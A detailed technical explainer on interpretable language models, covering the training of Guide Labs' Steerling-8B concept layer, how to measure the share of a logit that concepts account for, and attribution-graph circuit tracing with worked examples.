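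Storing a separate direction for every discovered concept would take about 414 million parameters. Madsen and colleagues instead build all the directions from the same 256 vectors, which takes about 27 million. The sum of the active discovered concepts therefore always lies in a 256-dimensional subspace of the 4,096-dimensional hidden state. In a test on a smaller model, this restriction did not harm predictions, but it lowered the concepts' share of the logits from about 90% to 80%.

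### Labels for 11 billion chunks

The known concepts need labels, and no existing library covered the range of text in a pretraining corpus. Madsen and colleagues made their own with a pipeline called Atlas, which has three stages:

1. Documents to tags. They split 6.6 million documents into 44 million chunks of roughly 150 tokens, or 256 for mathematics and code. A language model wrote 10 to 15 short tags for each chunk, covering such things as its topic, purpose and tone. This produced about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct.
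2. Tags to concepts. They sorted the tags by meaning into 80,000 clusters, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together, and discarded about 17,000 clusters whose tags did not fit together. A language model named and described the others. After merging near-duplicates, about 33,600 concepts remained, to which the researchers added 126 labels for tone, demographic references and alignment-related topics.
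3. Concepts to labels. They trained a classifier on 2.3 million of the chunks and used it to label the whole corpus, about 11 billion chunks.

Steerling learned from the classifier's labels, so their accuracy limits how much a reader can learn from a concept's name. A language model rated how well labels matched the text, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). The original tags averaged 3.62, the concepts derived from them 3.50, and the classifier's labels for new chunks 2.94, where 3 means "moderately present". Madsen and colleagues count any score of 2 or more as a success, although 2 means only a weak or tangential connection. In small samples of the tags and concepts, human raters gave scores about 0.4 points higher than the language model did. The names did well in a small human study, but the classifier may still have applied a good name to the wrong chunks.

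The labels apply to whole chunks, whereas the heads produce activations for single tokens. To compare the two, Madsen and colleagues treat each activation as the probability that the concept is present at that token. They then calculate the probability that it appears at least once in the chunk:

P = 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)…

Here p₁, p₂ and so on are the activations of one concept at the chunk's masked tokens. If the activations at four masked tokens are 0.5, 0.2, 0 and 0, P is 1 − 0.5 × 0.8, or 60%.

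A chunk label doesn't identify which token expresses the concept. An activation of just 0.01 at each of 150 tokens gives a P of 78%, so the model can nearly satisfy a label without activating the concept strongly at any token. Madsen and colleagues add up the tokens' contributions and report them by chunk. Reading a Steerling trace by chunk is also safer, because only about 400 million tokens of the model's training data were labeled individually.

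### Four losses

Training minimises the sum of four losses with equal weights:

loss = language modelling + concept + reconstruction + independence

The language-modelling loss measures how well the model predicts masked tokens from h̄. Without it, the model could learn to detect concepts well but write poor text.

The concept loss ties each known variable to its label. Without it, the variable called "sailing" could come to represent anything that helped prediction. The loss is −log P if the chunk has the label and −log(1 − P) if it does not, where P is the probability the model assigns to the concept, averaged over all known concepts. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes a missing label as unknown rather than negative, but the formula still penalises the model for detecting a concept that the classifier overlooked.

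Steerling's concept loss is only 0.002, mostly because each concept is rare. In its evaluation, the classifier assigned about eight labels per chunk. At that rate, giving all 33,732 concepts the same fixed probability would produce a loss of about 0.0023. Guide Labs also reports a more informative result, an AUC of 96.2% for detecting known concepts. AUC is the chance that a case with the concept gets a higher score than a case without it.

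The reconstruction loss discourages the model from leaving nearly everything in the remainder. Let k* be the known part calculated from the true labels instead of the predicted activations. The discovered concepts should then supply the rest of h:

reconstruction loss = average of ‖û − (h − k*)‖²

Madsen and colleagues write that the remainder is zero when û reaches this target. That is true only if the known head also predicts the labels correctly. Otherwise, substituting the target into the definition of r gives r = k* − k̂, the error in the known concepts.

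The independence loss penalizes discovered concepts that copy known ones. Without it, a discovered concept could copy "sailing", and a trace would split one influence between two entries. The loss is based on the squared covariance between k̂ and û over a batch of tokens, so it detects only linear relationships. For example, if x is −1, 0 or 1 equally often, x determines x², but their covariance is zero. The loss also doesn't separate known concepts from one another.

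Known and discovered concepts were hard to keep separate. The independence loss rose sharply in the last third of pretraining. It fell to 1.5 in mid-training, a shorter second stage, but instruction tuning raised it to 2.9, so the two kinds of concepts overlap more in the instruction-tuned model than in the base model.

### Withdrawing the labels and weakening the remainder

Early in training, the heads' predictions are unreliable. Relying on them too soon would make tokens harder to predict and encourage leakage, in which a variable picks up information its label does not describe. Training therefore begins by replacing the predicted known part with k* and the predicted discovered part with its target, h − k*.

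During pretraining, the probability of each replacement falls from 100% to 50%. The model has no true labels when it answers a question, so it also has to learn to work without them. Mid-training adds 150 billion tokens to the 1.2 trillion of pretraining. It gradually withdraws the remaining true labels for known concepts and uses the discovered head's own predictions throughout.

Withdrawing the labels too early makes concepts match their names less well, a problem that ordinary benchmarks don't measure. In a smaller model, Madsen and colleagues let the probability for known concepts fall to zero during pretraining. A language model then rated how well the tokens each concept promoted most strongly matched its name. The average rating was about 2.6 out of 5, compared with 3.7 when the probability stayed at 50%, although predictive ability was almost the same.

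During training, dropout sets randomly chosen parts of the remainder r to zero. If the model uses its own predicted concepts with the full remainder, the concept terms cancel out and h̄ equals h, so the language-modelling loss does not train the concepts to be useful. Removing part of r breaks this cancellation, so the concepts have to supply some of the missing information. Madsen and colleagues raised the dropout rate from 0.1 in pretraining to 0.3 in mid-training, and the concepts' measured share of the logits rose from 85% to 88%, although other settings changed at the same time.

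Mid-training also limits each token to its 32 strongest known concepts and 128 strongest discovered ones. Pretraining had already limited the known concepts to 16 but not the discovered ones. The mid-training limit makes explanations easier to read, though 160 concepts is still a long list. Without any limit, a logit would be the sum of 134,928 contributions, most of them tiny, because a sigmoid never quite reaches zero. Whatever the limit excludes goes into the remainder.

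### The cost in capability

Madsen and colleagues trained next-token models and diffusion models, each with and without the concept layer, on the same data. For four computing budgets per family, they tried several model sizes and estimated the lowest loss each budget could achieve. Curves through these points show that ten times the computing power lowered the loss by 13% for next-token models without the layer and by 15% for those with it. For diffusion models, the loss fell by 11% without the layer and 15% with it.

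The researchers conclude that the layer adds a small, fixed amount to the loss, regardless of scale. Their results suggest that this amount doesn't grow, but "fixed" is too strong, because the loss fell faster with scale in models with the layer than in those without it. If those trends continued far enough, the interpretable models would overtake the ordinary ones. Madsen and colleagues think the difference in trends is partly due to the smallest models, which the full list of concepts puts at a disadvantage. The concept layer makes up 89% of the parameters in a model with a 10-million-parameter backbone, but only about 4% of Steerling's.

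The comparison also covers only models much smaller than Steerling. Its largest training run used about 3 × 10²⁰ arithmetic operations, while Steerling's used 7.6 × 10²², roughly 250 times as many, and no model without the layer was trained at that scale. Results from the small models predicted Steerling's loss fairly well, at 2.61 compared with an actual 2.72. But those models had the layer, so the accurate prediction is evidence that training results are predictable and doesn't show how much the layer itself affects the loss.

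In an earlier comparison, Ismail and colleagues trained three sizes of each type of model and tested them on five benchmarks. The learning curves with and without the layer almost overlapped. Their layer had no remainder. Madsen and colleagues report that leaving out the remainder clearly worsened predictions, which is hard to reconcile with such a small gap between the curves.

The table compares the Steerling base model with other open models of similar size. The scores and approximate computing budgets come from Madsen and colleagues. HellaSwag tests everyday inference, MMLU tests knowledge across many subjects, and GSM8K tests school mathematics. The average covers these and four other benchmarks.

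| Model | Training compute | HellaSwag | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steerling-8B | 1× | 70.3 | 46.4 | 44.4 | 51.6 |
| LLaMA2 7B | 2× | 76.0 | 45.9 | 13.1 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek 7B | 2× | 75.4 | 48.2 | 17.4 | 49.3 |
| LLaDA 8B | 2× | 70.5 | 65.9 | 70.3 | 61.8 |
| OLMo 2 7B | 4× | 83.8 | 63.7 | 67.5 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 1 7B | 5× | 81.2 | 64.3 | 46.4 | 60.4 |
| LLaMA3 8B | 16× | 79.1 | 65.4 | 48.7 | 60.0 |

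Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling scores within about 10% of the other models on average. Those six models average 57.8, and Steerling's score is 11% lower. LLaMA2 and DeepSeek lower that average, and Steerling is 11 points, or 17%, behind the average of the other four.

LLaDA is the closest match to Steerling, as it is also a diffusion model and used only about twice as much computing power. It scores about the same as Steerling on HellaSwag but is 20 points ahead on MMLU and 26 ahead on GSM8K. The training data and schedule may explain much of this. Only slightly more than 100 billion of Steerling's 1.2 trillion pretraining tokens were mathematics or code. Madsen and colleagues also found that masking too many tokens late in pretraining had lowered Steerling's MMLU score, which mid-training then raised by 17 points. Because the models differ in so many ways, the table cannot isolate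 the concept layer's effect on the scores.

The gap was larger after instruction tuning. On a different set of six benchmarks, Steerling averaged 33.6 and LLaDA 54.7.

### Independent replication

Nobody outside Guide Labs appears to have retrained Steerling, so the evidence on its labels, scaling and capability comes from one team. A full replication would be expensive, since pretraining alone used 320 graphics processors for about 21 days.

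*Graphical Design of Interpretable Architectures* (Barbiero, 2026) restates the main parts of Guide Labs' architecture as a diagram and 33 lines of code, which makes the design easier to reimplement but does not test its results. Barbiero works at IBM Research and had given Guide Labs feedback on its technical report.

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested the released model on 400 short medical cases. They edited concepts to correct the hazards it had missed, but this worked no better than editing random concepts. They describe the concept library as medical, although only 8% of its concepts concern medicine. Their study tests control over the finished model, so it cannot show whether the training recipe would work again.

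### Choosing between fitted and built-in concepts

A built-in concept layer requires training a new model, so anyone explaining a model already in use will need a fitted dictionary. Dictionaries also work at any layer and can include concepts nobody thought to list.

The main advantage of a built-in layer is that its known concepts are named before training starts. Dictionaries trained with different seeds can list different concepts, whereas two training runs with the same labels would at least share the same list of known concepts. Madsen and colleagues argue that this makes explanations less arbitrary. But three quarters of Steerling's concepts are discovered ones, which have no labels to keep their meanings the same between runs. Somebody has to name them after training, as with a dictionary.

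The known concepts also feed directly into the output map, so the effect of an edit on a logit is easy to calculate. A fitted dictionary has this property only if it is fitted to the final hidden state, and even then the model was not trained to put information into the dictionary's directions.

Steerling's concept layer exposes only the last step of the computation. It can show that "sailing" raised the score of "harbour", but not how the preceding 32 layers activated "sailing". Ismail and colleagues use a gradient-based method to estimate which input tokens activated a concept, but it doesn't show the steps in between. Tracing those steps would require fitting dictionaries or transcoders to the earlier layers, as it would for any other model.

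## Calculating the share of one answer that concepts account for

In Steerling, the final hidden state is the sum of a known part k̂, a discovered part û and a remainder r. Because the output map is linear, each part makes its own contribution to a token's logit:

logit of *y* = (k̂ + û + r) · W_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + r · W_y

Suppose a model has to complete "The capital of Australia is", and the only serious candidates are "Canberra" (token A) and "Sydney" (token B). With invented numbers, the three terms might be:

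| Token | Known | Discovered | Remainder | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "Canberra" | 3.0 | 6.0 | −1.5 | 7.5 |
| B, "Sydney" | 1.0 | 6.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 |

Token B has the higher logit, so the model's top choice is "Sydney".

### The contribution of a single concept

The known and discovered terms are themselves sums over concepts. A concept with activation aᵢ and direction dᵢ contributes

contribution to *y* = aᵢ × (dᵢ · W_y)

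A strongly active concept can contribute little to a token's logit. If its activation is 0.9 and the dot product of its direction and the token's weights is 0.1, it adds 0.09 to the logit. A concept with an activation of 0.2 and a dot product of 5 adds 1.0. A list of reasons for a token should therefore rank concepts by contribution instead of activation.

A concept's contribution can also be negative. In Steerling, the direction for "academic and commercial publishing" points away from the weights of unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints". When Madsen and colleagues suppressed this concept by subtracting its contribution from the logits, the scores of those tokens rose.

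For a longer piece of text, Madsen and colleagues add up a concept's contributions over all positions *t* in a chunk:

contribution to chunk = sum over *t* of aᵢ,ₜ × (dᵢ · W_yₜ)

Here yₜ is the token the model produced at position *t*, so each position has its own activation and weights. The total grows with the length of the chunk, so totals from chunks of different lengths are hard to compare. Contributions can also cancel. If "sailing" adds 4 to the logit of "harbour" and subtracts 4 from that of "mortgage" later in the same chunk, its total is zero and it drops out of the ranking, even though it affected both tokens.

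### Exact sums

The remainder is whatever the concepts don't account for, so the sum would be exact even if the layer had no concepts. Madsen and colleagues warn that a dominant remainder would leave the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous".

A share of 100% can be equally uninformative. The earlier layer by Ismail and colleagues had no remainder, so its concepts supplied the whole logit regardless of what they meant. When Madsen and colleagues left the remainder out of a model with about 1.5 billion parameters, accuracy on HellaSwag levelled off at about 31%, compared with 36% for the version with a remainder and 25% for random guessing.

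Experimental evidence indicates that adding up correctly and identifying what matters are separate properties of attribution scores. In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) studied integrated gradients, which distributes a change in a token's logit over the input tokens, so the scores should add up to the whole change. In a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many subnetworks, the sum of the scores was often far from the actual change. Yet for 91% of the generated tokens, the scores ranked the input tokens better than random orderings did in a test that deleted the top-ranked tokens first. The size of the mismatch was only weakly correlated with success on this test (−0.26).

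### Steerling's measure of concept contribution

Madsen and colleagues calculate the concepts' share of a logit from the absolute sizes of the three terms:

concept contribution = (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |r · W_y|)

For token A this gives (3.0 + 6.0) / (3.0 + 6.0 + 1.5), or 86%. For token B it gives 7.5/8.0, or 94%. The absolute values keep every share between 0 and 100%. Without them, the concepts' share of A's logit would be 9.0/7.5, or 120%, because the remainder is negative.

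The reported figures are averages over predictions on text held out from training. The average rose from 62% to 85% during pretraining. Madsen and colleagues note that this happened as the output map came to depend more on the model's own predicted concepts and less on the true values that training had been substituting for them. The average was 87.6% after mid-training and 89.3% after instruction tuning.

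Guide Labs put the figure at "over 84%" in its release announcement but gave no formula. Both that figure and the 87.6% are for a base model trained on 1.35 trillion tokens, so they probably describe the same measure with different precision or on different text.

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) describes the measure as "the share of each prediction flowing through concepts". If the 84% follows the published formula, known and discovered concepts supplied, on average, 84% of the combined absolute size of the three terms in a token's logit. The quoted description is easy to misread as a share of the token's probability or as the percentage of tokens that concepts explain.

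### Known and discovered concepts

The formula counts the contribution of discovered concepts as explained. In the example, known concepts supply 3.0/10.5 of the total for token A, or 29%, and 1.0/8.0 for token B, or 13%. Most of the 94% explained for token B comes from discovered concepts, which had no labels during training.

Steerling's headline figures combine known and discovered concepts, but each kind's share is easy to calculate separately. Guide Labs' public code for the model includes a notebook that splits each predicted token's logit into known, discovered and remainder terms.

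Training with the reconstruction loss also partly accounts for a high combined share. Even if the labels covered very little of what the model needs, the discovered concepts could make up the difference and keep the combined share high.

Discovered concepts still contain recognisable patterns. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) lists examples such as British spellings, numbers written as words and the word "you" in six languages. On a coherence score calculated from the model's representations, discovered concepts mostly scored 0.20 to 0.30 and known ones 0.35 to 0.45. A language model rated the two kinds about equally crisp and useful.

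Discovered concepts are named after the tokens they promote most strongly, which makes some explanations circular. If a concept is called "British spellings" because it promotes words such as "colour", citing it as the reason for "colour" adds little. A reader would also need to know which inputs activate the concept. Someone who wants an explanation in words could reasonably count only the discovered concepts whose labels they have checked, and treat the others as part of the unexplained remainder.

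The split between the known and discovered concepts' shares also depends on how well training has separated the two kinds of concept. Instruction tuning raised Steerling's combined share, but it also increased the overlap between the two kinds, which made the split harder to interpret.

### When the remainder decides the answer

Both tokens in the example have a high share, 86% for A and 94% for B. Removing the remainder nevertheless changes the answer:

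| Token | Concepts | Remainder | Logit | Logit without remainder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, "Canberra" | 9.0 | −1.5 | 7.5 | 9.0 |
| B, "Sydney" | 7.5 | 0.5 | 8.0 | 7.5 |

With the remainder included, B's logit is 0.5 higher than A's, which would give B a probability of 62% if these were the only two tokens. Without the remainder, A's logit is 1.5 higher, which would give A a probability of 82%. The concepts account for most of each logit, but the remainder determines which is larger.

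The same thing can happen whenever two tokens get most of their support from the same concepts. Any concept that fits both "Canberra" and "Sydney" adds to both logits and so increases the concepts' share of each. But it does little to separate the two tokens, so a small remainder is enough to reverse a narrow lead.

The average share doesn't show how often this happens in Steerling. Guide Labs removed the remainder from the released model and found only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is better evidence than the share because it is based on the model's answers. But a benchmark score can stay the same while individual answers change, for example if removing the remainder corrected five answers out of 100 and made five others wrong. The percentage of answers that change would be more informative.

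### Explaining the difference between two tokens

A more useful calculation starts from the difference between the chosen token and a rival. Softmax divides by the same total for every token, so this total cancels in the ratio of two probabilities:

log(p_B / p_A) = logit of B − logit of A = (k̂ + û + r) · (W_B − W_A)

The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, and it splits exactly into the same three terms. A single token's probability does not split this way, and neither does its logarithm, because both depend on the sum of the exponentiated logits over all tokens, which is not linear in the hidden state.

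In the example, the terms for B minus A are:

- known concepts: 1.0 − 3.0 = −2.0
- discovered concepts: 6.5 − 6.0 = +0.5
- remainder: 0.5 − (−1.5) = +2.0

The concepts favour "Canberra" by a net 1.5 and the remainder favours "Sydney" by 2.0, so "Sydney" leads by 0.5. Steerling's formula uses absolute values, which sum to 2.5 for the concepts and 4.5 in total. The concepts' share of the difference is therefore 2.5/4.5, or 56%, far below their shares of the separate logits, 86% and 94%.

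A deeper problem is that the shares of separate logits can change even when the model's predictions do not. Suppose the same vector *v* is added to the weights of every token. Every logit changes by the same amount, h · v, so all probabilities stay the same. But h · v splits into a concept part and a remainder part, just as each logit does. If *v* adds 10 to every logit through the discovered concepts, the shares for A and B become 93% and 97%. If it adds 10 through the remainder, they become 51% and 42%. The hidden state, the concepts and the predictions are identical in both cases. The logit difference between A and B is unaffected, because *v* cancels in W_B − W_A.

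The same subtraction works for a single concept, whose contribution to the difference is aᵢ × (dᵢ · (W_B − W_A)). Suppose that a concept for Australian cities adds 4.0 to "Canberra" and 4.1 to "Sydney". It might be the largest contributor to either token, yet it adds only 0.1 to the lead of "Sydney" over "Canberra". If the concept subtracts 1.0 from "Paris", it contributes 5.1 to the lead of "Sydney" over "Paris". The concept therefore helps explain why the model named an Australian city, but it explains little about why the model chose the wrong one.

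The explanation depends on the rival, which the person asking has to choose. The runner-up is a sensible default, and a correct answer is a good choice when the model has made a mistake. Nguyen cites Yin and Neubig, who found in 2022 that explaining why a model produced one token rather than another gave different and more interpretable results than explaining the token alone.

If no single rival stands out, one can compare the chosen token with all tokens at once by replacing W_A with the probability-weighted average of every token's weights. The result describes how the chosen token's log probability responds to small changes in the hidden state. It is only approximate for large changes, such as removing a whole group of concepts.

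### Signs, sizes and cancellation

A report needs both signed and absolute figures because they have different weaknesses. Signed figures show whether each part raises or lowers the total, but when the total is small, they are easier to read in logits than as percentages. In the comparison of B with A, the concepts contribute −1.5 logits and the remainder contributes 2.0, for a total of 0.5. As percentages of that total, the contributions are −300% and 400%.

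Shares calculated from absolute values stay between 0% and 100%, but they don't show whether a term raises or lowers the logit. Suppose a third token, C, has a known term of 5.0, a discovered term of −5.0 and a remainder of 1.0. Its concept contribution is (5 + 5)/(5 + 5 + 1), or 91%, even though the two concept terms cancel and C's logit of 1.0 equals the remainder.

Cancellation within a group is harder to notice, because the formula sums each group's contributions before taking the absolute value. Token B's discovered term of 6.5 could consist of concepts that add 20.0 to the logit and others that subtract 13.5. The share would still be 94%, so it wouldn't show the cancellation. Editing a few of these concepts could then change the logit by much more than 6.5.

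Taking absolute values concept by concept does not solve this problem. If token B's known term comes from a single concept, the concepts' total becomes 1.0 + 20.0 + 13.5 = 34.5, and their share rises to 34.5/35.0, or 99%. The model is unchanged, and the share rises because the calculation now counts each concept separately but still treats the remainder as one number. The remainder's 0.5 could equally be the sum of +10.0 and −9.5, but its parts have no names, so there is no obvious way to divide it.

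A simple remedy is to report each group's positive and negative totals alongside the net. For token B's discovered concepts, these are +20.0 and −13.5, with a net of 6.5. A list of the top concepts should also include the most negative ones, since a concept that lowers the rival token's score can matter as much as one that raises the chosen token's score.

### Averages and individual tokens

An average share of 88% could mean that every token has a share of 88%, or that nine tokens out of ten have a share of 97% and the tenth has 7%. The second case is much worse if the tenth token is the name or number that answers the question.

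Steerling's measure weights every prediction equally, so a comma counts as much as "Canberra". For a particular answer, the share that concepts account for at the words that carry its meaning is more useful than the average over the whole text, and much more useful than an average over another group's validation set. For a longer text, the median and the lowest tenth of the shares show how much the share varies between words.

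Another useful figure is the percentage of tokens for which the top choice changes when the remainder is left out, which is the case the worked example describes. Calculating it requires the logits of the whole vocabulary, because a token that was neither the top choice nor the runner-up may come first without the remainder.

### What a reported share has to specify

Nguyen, of Guide Labs, argues that an attribution has no fixed meaning until someone states the question it answers. He calls this statement an attribution contract. It specifies the score, the output, the features that can receive credit, what is held fixed, and the process that generated the text. Nguyen's features are mostly parts of the input, but the same list applies to concepts.

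**Score.** A statement about "the prediction" should say which score it uses, because the attributions can depend on that choice. Nguyen applied integrated gradients to 120 factual questions and attributed the logit, log-probability and probability of the same token. The three rankings of the prompt tokens had correlations of only 0.47 to 0.62, where 1 would mean the same order. On average, any two rankings shared only 43 to 60% of their top five tokens. Raising only the token's own logit raises all three scores, but its log-probability and probability also depend on the logits of other tokens.

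The output to be explained might be one token, the difference between two tokens, or a whole span. Nguyen scores a span by summing the log-probability of each token given the text before it. Madsen and colleagues' chunk totals add up contributions to logits instead, so they can include amounts that raise every token's logit equally and have no effect on the text.

The share depends on which variables can receive credit. In Nguyen's experiment, the question received 25% of the total attribution and the words the model had already generated received 29%. Most of the rest went to formatting tokens. When Nguyen allowed only the prompt to receive credit, the ranking of the prompt tokens also changed, with a correlation of 0.63 between the two rankings. For concepts, a report should state whether discovered concepts count and whether they need a checked label. If it uses a fitted dictionary, it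 should also state whether the constant vector b counts. When two tokens are compared, b adds the same preference for every input, apart from any rescaling, so it can't explain what was special about this input.

The effect of removing concepts depends on whether the remainder is held fixed. If it stays at −1.5, removing the known concepts from token A lowers the logit from 7.5 to 4.5, as the decomposition predicts. If the layer instead recalculates the remainder as whatever the concepts leave over, the remainder becomes +1.5 and the logit stays at 7.5. In models that rescale the final hidden state, the effect also depends on whether the scale is recalculated after a part is removed.

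A next-token model calculates the logits for a position once, from the text before it. In Steerling, the hidden state at a masked position can change each time the model fills in another token in the same block. The relevant decomposition is the one from the step at which the model chose the token. Running the model again on the finished text would give a different decomposition, because the input would then include the token.

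### A reporting template

The template below covers one answer. The right-hand column fills it in for the choice of "Sydney" over "Canberra", assuming a next-token model.

| Item | What to report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Output and score | Chosen token, rival and difference in logits | "Sydney" over "Canberra", 8.0 − 7.5 = 0.5 |
| Process | Position and generation step | First token of the answer, given the prompt |
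| Eligible variables | Which concepts count, and where any constant goes | Known and discovered; no constant |
| Held fixed | Hidden state, remainder and scale | All three fixed |
| Signed contributions | Each group's net effect on the difference | Known −2.0, discovered +0.5, remainder +2.0 |
| Absolute share | Share of the difference, with the grouping used | Concepts 56%, from three group totals |
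| Cancellation | Positive and negative totals within each group | Needs the individual concepts' contributions |
| Without the remainder | New top token | "Canberra", by 1.5 |
| Spread | For longer answers: median, lowest tenth and percentage of top choices that change | Not applicable to one token |

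## Following a multi-step answer through its concepts

The calculation for "Canberra" and "Sydney" started from the final hidden state, so it showed which concepts made up each score but not how the model arrived at those concepts. Suppose a model completes "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the list of contributing concepts at the last layer includes "Texas" and "state capitals". Two different computations could produce this list. The model may have computed that Dallas is in Texas and then retrieved the capital of Texas. Or it may have learned that "Austin" tends to follow text about Dallas and capitals, with "Texas" active only because the text concerns Texas. The list can even omit a decisive concept that affected the logit only through later concepts.

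A trace can tell such cases apart only if it links concepts in earlier layers to concepts in later ones. Marks and colleagues did this in 2024 with features from sparse autoencoders, and called the results sparse feature circuits. Much of the later work follows Anthropic's *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), which describes how to build an attribution graph.

### Building an attribution graph

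An attribution graph explains one output token for one prompt. Its nodes are the input tokens, the active concepts at each layer and position, the method's errors, and the candidate output tokens. Each edge gives the direct effect of one node on another.

The first step is to replace the model's MLPs. An MLP is hard to trace through because it is nonlinear, so the effect of one concept on its output depends on which other concepts are present. A transcoder is a sparse network that learns to predict the MLP's output from its input:

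MLP output ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + b

A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but an autoencoder rebuilds the same hidden state it reads. An autoencoder can describe the state before and after an MLP without showing how the MLP turned one into the other. In a transcoder, each activation fᵢ is a weighted sum of the input, followed by a threshold, so a researcher can calculate how much each earlier concept contributed to it.

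Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder, which shortens the graphs because each feature reads the hidden state at one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and every later one. For the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", separate transcoders for each layer produced a path of seven features that all represented Copenhagen. The cross-layer transcoder needed only features in the first layer, and the average path from input to output fell from 3.7 steps to 2.3. But the shorter graph hid a series of layers in which "Copenhagen" and "Denmark" features activated each other. If the original model contains these interactions, the shorter graph misrepresents how it works.

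Training takes the most compute. Ameisen and colleagues estimate that it takes about 210 hours on one H100 graphics processor for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma 2 model and 3,844 hours for a 9-billion-parameter one.

Transcoders also make errors, which build up from layer to layer. When the researchers replaced every MLP in a small 18-layer model, the copy predicted the same next token as the original on only about half of the test prompts, which excluded easy ones where the original was more than 80% confident. The second step therefore corrects the copy for the specific prompt being studied. At each layer and position, the researchers record the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's version, and add it back as a constant called an error node.

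With the error nodes, the copy's logits match the original's exactly. As with the remainder in a concept layer, this match holds by construction, so it isn't evidence that the copy and the original reach the answer in the same way. Error nodes also have no incoming edges, so a trace that leads back to one stops there.

The two remaining nonlinear parts are the attention patterns, which are the weights that determine how much each position takes from earlier ones, and normalisation, which rescales the hidden state. The third step records both from the original run and holds them fixed, so what attention copies between positions is a linear function of the hidden state.

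Every direct effect between two concepts is now a simple product:

edge from *s* to *t* = activation of *s* × weight from *s* to *t*

The weight adds up all the direct routes from the output of *s* to the input of *t*, including those through attention. The weights of the edges into a concept sum to its input before the threshold is applied. In an invented example, a "Texas" concept receives 3.0 from "Dallas", 1.2 from "state", −0.4 from a concept for foreign countries and 0.7 from error nodes, for a total input of 4.5. If that exceeds the threshold, the concept's activation is also 4.5, of which 0.7 comes from error nodes.

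One backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients, gives all the edges into one node. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) reports that computing a whole graph, limited to the 7,500 most influential features, took seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so the next step is pruning. Ameisen and colleagues take the absolute value of every edge and scale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, and a node's influence on the output is the sum over all paths between them. If A is the matrix of scaled edges, a single formula gives the influence of every node on every other:

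B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

By default, pruning keeps the nodes that account for about 80% of the influence on the output and then, among those nodes, the edges that account for about 98% of the remaining influence. This typically leaves one node in ten and one edge in 500.

In the last step, the researchers group similar features by hand. When the 18-layer model completed "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", three features responded to "Digital" in different contexts. Only the word's first letter mattered for this prompt, so the researchers merged the three features into one "supernode". They tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they needed. The final diagram therefore depends on human judgement about which differences between features to ignore.

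### From Dallas to Austin

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the procedure to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. The model completed "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin".

In the graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features. Separately, "capital" features activate a group labelled "say a capital", which raises the logits of capital cities in general. "Texas" and "say a capital" both feed a "say Austin" group, which raises the logit of "Austin". The graph also contains direct edges from "Dallas" to "Austin", so the model took the two-step route and a shortcut at the same time, and both explanations for the final list of concepts were partly right.

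The researchers then tested the graph on the original model, by setting groups of features to negative multiples of their normal values:

| Change | Effect on other concepts | Effect on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Suppress "Dallas" | "Texas" and "say Austin" fall; "say a capital" hardly changes | Other state capitals |
| Suppress "say a capital" | Not needed for this test | Something other than a capital |
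| Replace "Texas" with "California" | Not needed for this test | "Sacramento" |

To make the last change, they took the "California" features from the same prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". This is the most convincing of the three tests. Suppressing a group might damage the computation in many ways, but swapping in "California" should produce "Sacramento" only if later steps look up the capital of whatever place the middle step represents. Swapping in places that are not US states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

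The changes in the answer are also better evidence than the changes in other concepts, because Lindsey and colleagues note that their way of intervening guarantees some of the direct effects in the graph but not the final output. Still, the swap shows only that the two-step route can determine the answer, not how much of the original logit came through that route rather than the shortcut.

### Rhymes and sums

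Features that influence a word can become active well before the model writes it. Claude 3.5 Haiku received a line of verse ending in "grab it" and continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, and they also influenced the choice of "like" before the rhyme.

Suppressing the "rabbit" features made the model write a line that led up to "habit" instead. When Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" in 25 poems, the line ended with that word 70% of the time. In the example they tested position by position, the intervention worked only at the line break. They found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they studied. In the others, the model may not have planned the word, or the transcoder may lack a feature for it.

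The model used several routes in parallel to add 36 and 59. One estimated the sum at about 92. Another combined "ends in 6" with "ends in 9" to give "ends in 5". Together they produced 95. When Ameisen and colleagues suppressed the features for the final 6, the last-digit route weakened, the route for the estimate stayed mostly intact, and the answer became 98.

The 8 is the last digit of 9 + 9, as if the model had used the second number's last digit in place of the missing one. If so, suppressing the final 9 should have produced 92, because 6 + 6 ends in 2, but the answer was 91. The graph correctly predicted which part of the answer would change, but not always what it would change to.

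A concept can also work both for and against an output. For "(4 + 5) * 3", the features for 4 + 5 raised the score of "9", the intermediate result, but also helped activate the features that led to the correct answer, 27.

### Replacement and completeness scores

Two scores describe how far a graph's concepts, as opposed to its error nodes, account for the output. Both use the unsigned influence from the pruning step:

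- The replacement score is the share of influence on the output that starts at input tokens and not at error nodes.
- The completeness score looks at the edges into each node and asks what fraction comes from tokens or concepts and not from error nodes. It averages this fraction over all nodes with incoming edges, weighted by each node's influence on the output.

A simple graph might have three nodes besides the output: the token "Dallas", the concept "Texas" and an error node. "Texas" gets 75% of its input from "Dallas" and 25% from the error node. The output gets 80% of its input from "Texas" and 20% from the error node.

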